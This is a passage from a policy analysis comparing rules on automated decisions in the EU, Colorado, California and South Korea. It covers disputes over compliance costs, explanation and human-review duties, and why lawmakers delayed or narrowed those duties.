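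The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used these figures to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS replied that the critics had misread their study. They said the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies starting from nothing, and that many firms already had quality management systems.

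The CEPS researchers were defending their own work, but they were right about the 17%. The critics were also right that an average cost per system can hide a large burden on small firms. A company that spends €330,000 on a quality management system and sells 20 high-risk products pays €16,500 per product, while a start-up with one product has to recover the full €330,000 from it.

Both sides based their forecasts on a draft of the Act, and nobody has yet measured the cost of compliance because the high-risk duties haven't started. In Colorado, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the attorney general has not published a quantitative estimate of his rules' cost. Without better figures, lawmakers cannot tell whether explaining decisions, reviewing them or documenting everything else costs the most.

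### California and South Korea

California's rules on automated decisions start to apply on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. The rules don't cover software if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's privacy agency had considered including software that substantially helped a person to decide, but narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025.

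A landlord whose employee properly reviews every tenant score would therefore be exempt from California's rules but probably not from Colorado's. California's exemption encourages companies to involve people in decisions, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate that involvement. When California's rules do cover a tool, people can ask how it processed their data. Businesses must also let them either opt out beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

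South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Companies must tell people when they use generative AI or "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk class. For high-impact systems, they must also arrange human supervision and, as far as technically feasible, be able to explain the result and the main criteria behind it and outline the training data. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

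| Law | Explanation | Human role | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The decision and the system's role | Review on request | Commercial reasonableness |
| California | How the system used the person's data | Opt-out or appeal | No duty if a person was properly involved |
| South Korea | The result and the main criteria | Supervision of high-impact systems | Technical feasibility |
| EU AI Act | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Monitoring, with power to override and stop | Oversight only as appropriate and proportionate |

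### Three explanations for the retreat

The claim that these duties are technically impossible has the least support. Colorado removed the words "if technically feasible" from its right to human review and kept a duty to explain adverse outcomes, while the EU left Articles 13 and 14 as they were. The best evidence for the claim is that South Korea requires explanations only where they are technically feasible, which suggests that its lawmakers expected that some systems could not provide them. Lawmakers can also keep a duty that nobody could fully meet if its wording is vague enough. The decisions in Colorado and the EU therefore show that lawmakers there did not consider the duties impossible, but not that the duties can be met.

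Lack of preparation explains much of the EU's delay. The standards and guidelines were late, many authorities weren't ready, and the Commission first proposed that the duties start soon after this support was in place. Lack of preparation explains less of what happened in Colorado, where lawmakers deleted duties they could have postponed again.

Political pressure best explains why Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination, the part of the law the Justice Department had attacked. It probably influenced the EU too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay. The missing standards justified postponing the duties that depend on them, such as designing a system for oversight, but lawmakers also postponed simpler duties. For example, a supermarket now has until December 2027 to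 tell its cashiers that software ranks them, although it doesn't need a technical standard to do that.
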